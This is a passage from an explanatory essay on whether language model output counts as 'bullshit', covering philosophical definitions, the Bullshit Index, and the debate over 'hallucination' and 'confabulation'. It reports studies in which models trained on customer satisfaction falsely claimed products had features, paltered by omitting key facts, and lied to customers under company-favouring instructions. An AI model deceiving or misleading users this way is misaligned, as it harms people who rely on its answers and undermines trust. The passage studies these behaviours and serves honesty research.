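Wyatt wants to keep Cova's idea without needing an account of what is interesting or who is competent. He defines an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He also lists nine features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit, including being trivial, vague, misleading, inaccurate or completely fabricated. These features aren't part of the definition, but they matter because an assertion with one of them will often be of no use to the person asking.

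The reading list fails Wyatt's test because the aim was to find articles and it contains none. The referee report passes because the aim was to improve the draft. Landes would still call the report bullshit, though of a kind that a careful reader can learn from. Even Landes' bluff about the Monet wasn't bullshit by Wyatt's test, because it helped his companion see the painting better.

Cova returns to the speaker's mind to define the activity of bullshitting. He holds that a bullshitter cares more about the general impression he makes than about what exactly his audience comes to believe, and is aware that nothing he has offered justifies that impression. A language model would have to communicate, care and be aware of things to meet this definition. Wyatt avoids all three requirements by calling a process "bullshit-conducive" if it produces bullshit more often than not, and counting anything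 that runs such a process as bullshitting. His examples include speculating on subjects one knows little about and writing the script for a car commercial.

This lets Wyatt account for the lucky guess. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right about the year the bridge opened, and a wrong year would be no use to the user. Guessing then produces bullshit 60% of the time, so the model is bullshitting even when the year is correct and the answer isn't bullshit. With an 80% chance of being right, it would not be bullshitting. The dividing line is one half, the same as on a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

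Wyatt's definition doesn't settle how to describe the process, though, and the verdict depends on the description. Claude Opus 5.5 is wrong in roughly one in five of the answers it gives to Artificial Analysis' hard questions, so it isn't bullshitting if the process is "answering hard questions". But if the process is "naming a stranger's birthday without knowing it", almost any model that does so is bullshitting, since a random guess is right about once in 365 attempts.

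Wyatt does allow that a model's disposition to produce bullshit depends on context. He imagines someone asking a model for the birth year of Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved. A model trained only on medical articles, and trained always to answer, is disposed to produce bullshit here, while a model trained on a wide range of texts about early American history, which answers only when it has the information, is not. Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters "in only a rather weak sense", meaning that they produce bullshit in some contexts and not in others, a standard by which most people are bullshitters too.

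### Whole answers and single claims

Wyatt words his definition for single assertions, but he applies it to whole responses in his two examples. The distinction matters a great deal for answers that are mostly right, though not for a reading list on which every item is invented.

| Answer | Cova | Wyatt, whole answer | Wyatt, single claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong birthplace | No | No | Yes |
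| B. "Reduces symptoms" | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| C. One school's account of the war | Arguable | No | Probably not |
| D. Strong returns, no mention of risk | Probably | No | No |
| E. One article in ten does not exist | Yes | No | Yes, for that article |
| F. Correct year, guessed | No | No | No |

Judged as a whole, each of the six answers furthers at least one of the user's aims, so none is bullshit. The biography informs her about the scholar, and the reading list gives her nine real articles. An answer fails the test only if it is useless, and small untruths mostly occur in useful answers, so the test misses nearly everything that worried Wachter and colleagues.

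Judging single claims solves this problem for the birthplace and the missing article, since neither helps anyone. It would also change any count of bullshit. Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies of 20 claims each, with one wrong claim in each biography. They contain no bullshit if each answer is judged as a whole, but 1,000 pieces of it, or 5% of all claims, if each claim is judged separately. The process is still far from bullshit-conducive, so the model would be producing bullshit without bullshitting, which Wyatt explicitly allows.

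The repair doesn't help with omissions. "The fund has shown strong returns" is true, and it tells the user something she wanted to know. The fault is the missing sentence about risk, and a missing sentence isn't a claim. Similarly, each statement in the account of the First World War may be sound, and a reader sees the one-sidedness only by reading them together. One could also count the claims that an answer implies, such as "this fund is a sensible place for your savings", but somebody would have to decide what those are, and Cova doubts that even the menu implies anything more precise than a general impression.

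Wyatt's treatment of the menu suggests a different repair. In his version, a New Zealander in Nice who speaks little French asks a waiter about a dish, and the waiter gives its grand name in English. Wyatt holds that the reply furthers none of the diner's aims, because it misleads him into expecting something complex and unusual. But the diner at least learns from "Prince of the Seas" that the dish is seafood, which would matter if he disliked fish. Wyatt's verdict makes more sense if an assertion has to help an inquiry more than it harms it. On that reading, the sentence about the fund is bullshit for the retired teacher but not for the journalist. This seems right, but the test then depends on who is asking, as does the Oxford definition's requirement of "vital" context.

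Judging single claims also means that much smaller faults count as bullshit. If a careful historian misreads one date and prints it, her claim furthers no aim of her readers, so it is bullshit by Wyatt's test. Cohen would probably not have called it that, since he reserved the term for arguments and texts with much worse defects, and Cova would find the date too mundane. Wyatt could restrict the test to assertions that are worthless in some more serious way, but he would then need a standard of seriousness, and much of what he removed from Cova's definition was there to supply one.

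## An experiment that measures indifference to truth

Hicks and colleagues infer a model's indifference to truth from how developers build it, while Cohen and his followers prefer to judge the text. Neither approach can show whether a particular kind of training makes a model more indifferent. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing what models claimed with what they seemed to treat as true, before and after training that rewarded customer satisfaction.

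### The Bullshit Index

The measure needs two numbers for each statement. The belief, *p*, is the probability the model assigns to the statement being true. The claim, *y*, is 1 if the model presents the statement to the user as true and 0 if it presents it as false. Liang and colleagues estimate the belief by asking the model a short question with fixed answers ("1) Yes, it contains the feature") and recording the probability of the first token of its reply. They determine the claim by having a language model read what the assistant told the user.

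The Bullshit Index is then

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}|, \qquad r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where μ₁ is the average belief in the statements claimed as true, μ₀ the average belief in those claimed as false, σ_p the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* the share of statements claimed as true. The quantity r_pb is the point-biserial correlation, which is an ordinary correlation in which one of the variables has only two values. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they hardly follow them at all.

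Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in six statements. Their standard deviation is about 0.311. If the model claims that only the first three are true, the two averages are 0.8 and 0.2 and *q* is one half, so the correlation is 0.6 ÷ 0.311 × 0.5, or about 0.96. Other patterns of claims give very different results:

| Statements claimed as true | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
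|---|---|---|
| The first three | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| The last three | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| All but the fourth (belief 0.3) | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All but the sixth (belief 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| All six | Undefined | Undefined |

The second row shows a consistent liar, who claims exactly what she disbelieves. Her claims depend on her beliefs as much as an honest person's do, and she gets the same low score because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. An honestly mistaken model also scores low, because the formula doesn't include the actual facts. If the first three statements were all false, a model that believed and claimed them would still score 0.04. This matches Frankfurt's view that liars and honest people both pay attention to the truth as they see it. It also means that a low index doesn't guarantee honesty or accuracy.

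The last two rows show a weakness in the index. The model that claims everything except the least likely statement still uses its beliefs, but it needs very little confidence to call something true. Its index is ten times that of the first model, so the measure mixes indifference to truth with a willingness to claim unlikely things. A model that claims everything has no index, because there is no μ₀ to calculate, even though a salesman who says yes to every question is a very clear case of indifference. The formula also has no value for the answer "I don't know".

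### The shopping experiment

The main experiment uses Marketplace, a set of 1,200 invented shopping scenarios. In each one, a customer can see the prices of three products and asks which has a feature she needs, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant can see the table of features. Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each scenario and wrote three versions of its entry, in which the feature was present, absent or not specified. They chose the cheapest product because the customer would most like that one to have the feature, so an honest "no" would disappoint her.

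They tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF. The trained versions came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group. In that paper, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, for 10,000 training examples per task. The "human feedback" in RLHF therefore came from a simulated human. It chose before finding out whether the product really had the feature.

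Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature in the following shares of scenarios:

| What the table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% where the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% where it was absent. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b correctly wrote that two of the microwaves had one and that the table was unclear about the third. Afterwards it claimed that all three had the button, and recommended the third because it was the cheapest.

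The model had the facts in its prompt, so ignorance can't explain its false claims. Liang and colleagues found that after training, the model asserted features much more often, even when its answer to the belief question gave them a low probability. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the training barely confused the model about the facts and mainly made it less likely to report them.

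Some of the rise in the index may come from a greater readiness to make positive claims. Averaged over the three conditions, Llama-3-8b made a positive claim in 40% of scenarios before training and 83% afterwards, and the worked example shows how a lower threshold for making claims can raise the index by itself. The trained model's claims also still depended somewhat on the facts, since it was less likely to claim a feature that was absent than one that was present. The association between the table and the claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. That is a large drop, but Liang and colleagues' description of the result as "largely indifferent" seems a little strong.

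The experiment bears on the disagreement between Wachter and colleagues, who think that training makes assistants partly responsive to truth, and those who call the assistants' output bullshit. It shows that some training makes models less responsive to truth. But the only reward was the satisfaction of a customer who could not check anything. Commercial developers also reward correct answers, and the experiment did not test the combined effect. Its two small models also can't represent the leading assistants of late 2026, which differ widely even in how often they guess.

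### Four forms of misleading text

An index can't describe what is wrong with a particular answer. For that, Liang and colleagues adapted four categories from *Calling Bullshit*, a book by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent and persuasive text with no useful content. An example is a sales pitch about a red car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering uses true statements to mislead, as in the fund example.
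- Weasel words are vague expressions that avoid commitment, such as "many experts say".
- Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence, such as an unsupported promise that drones will greatly reduce delivery times.

OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the answers. Besides Marketplace, Liang and colleagues used a set of political prompts and a new test called BullshitEval, which has 100 assistant roles, each with four versions of the background information and six questions, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. Many of the roles are sales jobs, such as selling a used car whose engine misfires, so the test doesn't represent everyday questions.

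All four forms became more common after RLHF. The table also gives the results of a regression for Marketplace, which estimates how much the customer's utility differed when an answer contained each form, holding the other three constant. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the maximum is 1.

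| Form | Rise in Marketplace | Rise in BullshitEval | Rise in political prompts | Effect on utility before RLHF | Effect on utility after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering thus became the most harmful form, with an effect of nearly half the range from −1 to 1. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the model named the two that had one and picked the cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended another for $268, saying it "may meet your requirement", and left out that its table didn't specify the filter.

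The regression can't prove that paltering caused the losses. An assistant has the most reason to palter when the cheap product lacks the feature, which is also when a purchase is most likely to go wrong. The formula contains only the four forms, so it doesn't adjust for this.

Weasel words are a more doubtful category. The instructions for the judge list "might" and "could" among the warning signs, so an assistant that expresses honest uncertainty may be counted as bullshitting. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, treat a failure to signal uncertainty as a defect. Weasel words were the most common form of bullshit in answers to the political prompts, and GPT-4o-mini used them in 91% of its answers to one group of questions about conspiracy theories. Some of those answers may have been suitably cautious rather than evasive, but the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

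People also disagreed about the labels. For each form, ten people judged each of 30 answers, 1,200 people in all. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. But the majority verdict is a weak standard when people barely agree. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning first and agreed with the judge 89% to 96% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them.

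By these definitions the fund answer is paltering, and the one-sided account of the First World War probably is too. The wrong birthplace, the non-existent article and the guessed year for the bridge are unverified claims if the assistant had no support for them. "Reduces symptoms" is harder to classify, because the source supports a narrower version of the claim. The index can't be calculated for any of the six alone, since a correlation needs a set of statements. It would tend to rise if a model regularly stated as fact years that it rated only 40% likely, but not if the model gave a wrong birthplace that it rated almost certain.

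### Step-by-step reasoning and conflicts of interest

Liang and colleagues also tested whether prompts change the four forms, this time with larger models such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by 20.9% and 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Most models used fewer weasel words. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

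Some prompts gave the assistant a conflict of interest by making it serve both the user and an institution with its own commercial aims. These prompts had a more uniform effect, increasing all four forms. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Neither kind of prompt significantly changed the Bullshit Index, which was already 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These high values are hard to interpret. They come from BullshitEval scenarios in which the prompt states a drawback, such as a fund's high risk, and the "claim" is whether the assistant disclosed it. A model that understood its prompts would believe all these statements, so its beliefs would vary too little for its claims to track them. If it disclosed 19 drawbacks out of 20, its index could still be close to 1, and if it disclosed them all, the index would be undefined. The paper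 also prints correlations that are ten times too large for the index values beside them (−0.48 next to 0.952, for example), so at least one of the two columns is wrong.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests conflicts of interest in newer models and does a better job of checking what they believe. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 customer-service cases. A model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the benchmark scores it for lying only if it answers correctly. The model then deals with a simulated customer under private instructions that favour the company but never mention lying. GPT-5.5 told no lies under these instructions and Claude Opus 4.8 almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54% of cases. The 18 models averaged about 25%.

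So a conflict of interest doesn't affect all current models the way it affected those of 2024, at least where lies are concerned. KnownLieBench counts an answer as a lie only if it contains a false claim that the judge can quote. A model that misled the customer only by leaving something out would pass.

### Later evidence on training

No direct replication of the shopping experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, but related studies suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that honesty consistently declined when models were trained on conversations that biased simulated users preferred. Liang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, and again no real users took part.

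El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about eight billion parameters to write sales pitches that a simulated audience would prefer. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for one model, and from 2.28% to 2.60% for the other. The first model's rate rose by 57% in relative terms, but still amounted to fewer than one pitch in 50, compared with more than two-thirds of the "feature absent" scenarios in the shopping experiment. The tasks were different, and El and Zou instructed their models to stay truthful. A reward for approval may therefore do less damage when other instructions oppose it.

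In the KnownLieBench study, training for honesty reduced lying significantly, while rewards that favoured the company didn't increase it beyond what chance could explain. The researchers call these experiments small, so they can't rule out a moderate effect.

### Whether the model has beliefs

Bergstrom and Ogbunu denied that a language model has beliefs "in the conventional sense". They wrote that bullshit requires somebody to have an intention, but that the intention can belong to the designers, who build a system to impress people without taking enough care over truth. Liang and colleagues disagree and treat AI systems as agents. They use "effective belief" for how a model internally represents reality and "effective intent" for which outcomes it prioritises. They connect the shopping experiment with hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead.

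The index doesn't depend on who is right about whether models have beliefs. One can measure whether the needle of a car's fuel gauge follows the sensor in the tank without supposing that the gauge believes anything. The experiment doesn't settle the question of intent. Researchers chose satisfaction as the reward, and the models became better at producing it. One can describe this as the models' effective intent or, as Bergstrom and Ogbunu do, as the result of a decision by their designers.

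A more practical worry is that the probability of a first token may not measure the model's belief well. Liang and colleagues accept that it may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that a belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform and used, which a single verbal report can't establish. The requirement of use creates a puzzle for the index, because the closer the index gets to 1, the less the supposed belief influences what the model says, and the less reason there is to call it a belief.

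One answer is that the belief may affect other behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained versions of a model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to assert falsehoods. It then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to measure how strongly each version still represented the truth. All of them asserted the falsehoods, but those that represented the truth more strongly generally behaved worse in other ways.

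Other researchers have tried to improve on token probabilities. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) elicited a model's beliefs, then checked whether the model contradicted them under pressure. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) used a probe to score how a model represents the truth when it is asked neutrally and when a user insists on a wrong answer. The difference between the two scores helps identify sycophantic answers.

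Their method had modest success on three small models, scoring between 0.55 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A baseline built on token probabilities scored 0.5 or less, but it measured those probabilities while the user was pressuring the model, so its low score doesn't discredit Liang and colleagues' use of a neutral question. Shiromani and colleagues add that they use "internal belief" only as shorthand, not as a philosophical claim. Self-reports have similar limits. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models how likely an answer is to be true and how firmly they could defend it, but warns that neither report directly establishes what a model believes.

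### Feedback after the outcome

On their project page, Liang and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a remedy from the earlier paper, *RLHS*. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. With hindsight simulation, she first decides what to buy, a program simulates the outcome (the television arrives and does or doesn't have an OLED screen), and then she gives her rating.

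In a simplified form, the two ratings are

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world (such as which features the television has), *z* is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and *U* is how well things turn out for her. In the first formula, she estimates *s* from her own beliefs *b*, which the assistant has just influenced, so the assistant can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. In the second, *s* comes from a simulation *P* that the conversation doesn't affect. The assistant can improve its rating only through what she decides to do, and misleading her usually leads to a worse decision.

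The researchers tested this on 200 people, who used a version of Llama-3-8b trained with either immediate or hindsight feedback. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 with immediate feedback and 3.69 with hindsight feedback. After people learned what they had bought, the first rating fell to 2.65, while the second was 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight feedback, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. A misleading assistant can therefore seem as good at the time as a more truthful one, which is a reason to distrust immediate ratings.

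Training on shopping alone also raised the average score on a separate set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50. Ordinary RLHF lowered it only to 0.43, so its severe harm in the shopping task barely extended to these tests.

The method works best when the outcome arrives soon and is easy to recognise. A customer notices that her television has the wrong screen, but someone who reads a wrong birthplace may never find out. The fund falls in between, because an investor may be delighted with the advice that hid the risk if the fund happens to do well. A simulation would have to include enough bad outcomes to reveal the problem. Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated situations will need other forms of simulation. The method predates the Bullshit Index, and the paper on the method tests utility and satisfaction instead.

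### Other measures of "bullshit"

In *The BS-Meter*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2025) measure style. They collected 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature* and had ChatGPT write an imitation of each from its title. They then trained two classifiers to tell the groups apart, one based on word frequency and the other on the context of words. The average of the two classifiers' scores places any text on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means it resembles both groups equally.

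British party manifestos averaged 49.36 and transcripts of everyday speech 9.40. Texts likely to come from "bullshit jobs", the anthropologist David Graeber's term for jobs that even the people doing them can't justify, averaged 52.47, compared with 28.87 for texts from other jobs. Trevisan and colleagues conclude that politicians talk like ChatGPT and ordinary people like scientists, but a score of 49 puts the manifestos halfway between ChatGPT and *Nature*. Casual conversation is also unlikely to be as precise as a scientific paper, so its low score may only mean that it lacks ChatGPT's polish. The meter doesn't check facts, so a wrong birthplace would hardly change a biography's score.

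Arena, a website that compares models, describes BullshitBench, which tests how models respond to other people's nonsense. Its second version has 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Across 88 configurations, the share of questions that a model clearly challenged ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top. More reasoning often made no difference or made the result worse. A model could do well on this test and still palter when asked about a fund's returns, because that question makes sense.

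## Hallucination, confabulation and the other names in use

People usually call an assistant's false statements "hallucinations" rather than "bullshit" or "careless speech". The main alternative is "confabulation". Both "hallucination" and "confabulation" come from medicine, and several psychiatrists have objected to how people apply them to software.

### What the words mean in medicine

A hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, such as a voice that someone hears when nobody is speaking. Hallucinations can affect any of the senses and may be a symptom of schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. Pantsar and Fabry note that healthy people have them too, for example after a bereavement.

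Confabulation mainly concerns memory. A patient with dementia who can't recall yesterday may describe a trip to the market that never happened. She isn't lying, because she believes what she says. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) describes confabulation as producing wrong details without recognising that they are wrong.

Researchers disagree about what counts as confabulation. According to Pantsar and Fabry, some require a false memory, while others include any sincere statement that is inaccurate or badly supported by evidence. Under the wider definition, young children and healthy volunteers in decision-making experiments confabulate.

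### How "hallucination" became the standard word

AI researchers were already using "hallucination" in the 1980s, in work on language processing and image enhancement. Bergstrom and Ogbunu add that in 2015 it appeared in nearly every article about DeepDream, a Google program that produced dreamlike pictures. *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?*, published on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, traces the term to a February 2023 article about Bing's chatbot by the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose. Roose can't have coined the usage, but it reached the general public at about that time. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* (2024) mentions that Cambridge Dictionary made it word of the year.

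In research on language, hallucination typically meant a mismatch with a specific source, such as the article a program was summarising. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Pantsar and Fabry quote, similarly defined it as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the word might make the model seem human and give people a wrong idea of how it learns, but used it anyway.

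By September 2025, OpenAI's researchers had dropped the reference to sources from the definition. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and in a post for general readers they describe them as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Their paper also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. These are intrinsic hallucinations because the right answer, 1, can be worked out from the prompt.

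Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative definition of hallucination as content with no basis in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions agree in their proofs because the proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. With real training text, the definitions differ. A model that repeats a popular myth states a falsehood, but that falsehood has a basis in its training data.

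Some recent definitions are much broader. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* (2026) includes text that "deviates from user expectations" in its definition. Taken literally, this would count a truthful reply that a television doesn't have an OLED screen as a hallucination if the customer had expected it to have one. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) concludes that no precise definition is universally accepted and that some published definitions contradict each other.

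### Objections to "hallucination"

A language model can't misperceive anything, because it perceives nothing. Smith and colleagues say that the model is making things up, not seeing something that isn't there. Pantsar and Fabry add that producing text is a kind of action. A false sentence would therefore not be a hallucination even if a chatbot could perceive.

The comparison with human hallucination works better for programs that transcribe speech. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially when a recording is silent or the speaker is unclear. People who hear voices are also more likely than others to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. Whisper has no experiences, but it does have an input that it can misinterpret. By the same reasoning, a model that misreports a document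 in its prompt comes closer to hallucinating than one that invents a birthday. The word therefore suited its older, narrower use better than its current one.

Hicks and colleagues think the metaphor also encourages the wrong solution, because it implies that giving a model real sources would fix its errors. They are too pessimistic about retrieval, which de Boer and colleagues list among the methods that keep a model's output closer to its sources.

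Another objection to "hallucination" is that it implies a malfunction, when false answers come from the same process as true ones. Bergstrom and Ogbunu argue that ChatGPT is working exactly as its makers designed it even when it produces a claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars.

They are right about the basic mechanism, but answers that a model invents can still differ measurably from answers that it has learned. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, although the question hasn't changed. In its simplest form, the method asks a question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

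$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Five of one and five of another give 0.69, which suggests that the model is guessing. Next-token prediction produces both patterns, yet it is useful to have a word for one of them.

Critics also worry about blame. The journalist Benj Edwards, writing for Ars Technica in April 2023, warned that talk of hallucination might let companies blame the model for faulty output instead of taking responsibility. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since the word may help hide a weakness in the product. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, are a partial counterexample. They use the word freely but attribute the problem to how developers train and test models, although this spreads the blame across the whole field. An experiment could test whether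 the word affects readers' judgements. Two groups could read the same news story, with "hallucination" in one version and "error" in the other, and then say who was at fault.

Psychiatrists have raised the question of stigma. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, argue that the term "hallucination" stigmatises both people who hallucinate and AI systems, but they give no evidence of either effect. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo also consider the word potentially stigmatising, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They prefer specific labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization", which might help developers find out how each kind of error arises.

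Emsley (2023) called for harsher terms in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*. He had asked ChatGPT which brain regions to examine in a study of antipsychotic drugs. It suggested the thalamus and supplied five references. The first was a real study with a different focus, and he couldn't trace three of the others. When he questioned one reference, ChatGPT produced an apology and a "correct" version, but that version and the next were also wrong.

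Emsley calls these results fabrications and falsifications, terms that the US Office of Research Integrity uses for scientific misconduct. Fabrication is making up data or results, and falsification is manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the research is misrepresented. He cites a study of 115 references that ChatGPT generated for medical articles, in which 47% were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were both real and accurate. Counting only the fabrications would give 47%, while including falsifications could raise the total to 93%.

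His terms also partly share the problem of referring to illness. He ends by comparing ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, a psychiatric term for compulsive lying.

### The case for "confabulation"

Emsley accepts "confabulation" as the better description if one assumes no malice. Edwards had recommended it for a similar reason. A person who confabulates fills a gap in memory without meaning to deceive, and ChatGPT fills gaps in its data with plausible words. Bergstrom and Ogbunu also prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", the other medical term, but they prefer "bullshitting" to both.

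Smith and colleagues write that "confabulation" conveys that a model builds its answer from learned patterns and context, but that the word is less well known and less vivid. They also extend the analogy to the brain. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves the more literal and overoptimistic left hemisphere in charge. In their view, a doctor who checks a model's output does the job of the right hemisphere. Having a doctor check the output is sensible, but the case for it doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

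The word "confabulation" gained official standing in July 2024, when NIST, the US standards agency, listed it second among 12 risks in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The category includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output in the same context. It also includes invented reasoning and citations, and false claims to be human.

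NIST treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names for confabulation. In a footnote, it reports complaints that those two words attribute human characteristics to software, but it doesn't mention that "confabulation" is open to the same complaint. NIST is also inconsistent about whether confabulation is a malfunction. In the main text, it calls confabulation a natural result of how developers design generative models, but in another footnote it suggests grouping it with risks "from malfunction".

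### Objections to "confabulation"

Hatem and colleagues had originally proposed "AI confabulations" in a letter to a medical journal. Teva Brender, the doctor they were writing to, agreed that "hallucinations" should be dropped but replied that "confabulations" also made the software seem alive. This persuaded them to switch to "AI misinformation". AuntMinnie quotes Thornton's earlier claim that "confabulation" would avoid further stigma, which seems doubtful because the word describes a symptom of dementia.

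Hicks and colleagues object to "confabulation" mainly because it suggests a sincere speaker. A patient who confabulates is trying to say what happened but misremembers it, whereas they don't think ChatGPT is trying to report anything. Smith and colleagues see it as an advantage that the word doesn't imply consciousness, but they also define confabulation as producing a false memory, and a false memory normally belongs to someone who seems to remember.

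Pantsar and Fabry explain that, in the philosophy of memory, a person confabulates when she seems to remember an event from her own past that never happened or that resembles a real one only by coincidence. Chatbots have no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate, largely unconsciously, to make sense of their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

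De Boer and colleagues accept most of this but still defend the word. They compare only the observable behaviour of patients and models, which both fill gaps with something coherent, and say the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Their account of memory also helps answer the complaint that true and false outputs come from the same process. Healthy people rebuild their memories partly from general knowledge of how things usually go, so the process that produces false memories also helps produce true ones. Doctors still find it useful to name the false ones.

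A more practical difficulty is that many errors don't fill a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that miscounts the Ds in a word has been given the word. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) reports a study in which more than 64% of the errors involved faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review cautions that the figure comes from a single study, but gap-filling would be a poor description of those errors.

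"Confabulation" was supposed to be clearer than "hallucination", but it now has several incompatible meanings. Writers who want the word to be precise exclude many kinds of error. De Boer and colleagues exclude errors that a model learned from bad training text, because such a model is "simply misinformed". The semantic entropy paper counts a claim as a confabulation only if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This excludes consistent errors and systematic failures of reasoning. NIST's definition includes all of these errors, as long as the result is false and the system states it confidently.

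### Whether the old meaning matters

The obvious defence of both words is that technical terms often lose their original associations, as "mouse" has in computing. Pantsar and Fabry mention that AI took "neuron" from brain science, and that brain science took "circuit" and "coding" in return. Kalai and colleagues rely on this defence in practice when they say once that hallucination in models "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience" and then use the word throughout.

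Pantsar and Fabry offer four replies to the claim that these metaphors are harmless. First, people on every side of the dispute criticise one another's metaphors, so they evidently don't think them harmless. Second, metaphors shape how researchers understand a new subject. Third, some users may take the words literally and start to believe that a chatbot has perceptions or feelings. Fourth, people may gradually lose sight of the differences between humans and machines.

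The first reply shows only that the participants care about the question. The third is more plausible, since some people turn to chatbots for emotional support. But the word "hallucination" probably has little influence compared with a product that writes "I" and apologises for its mistakes.

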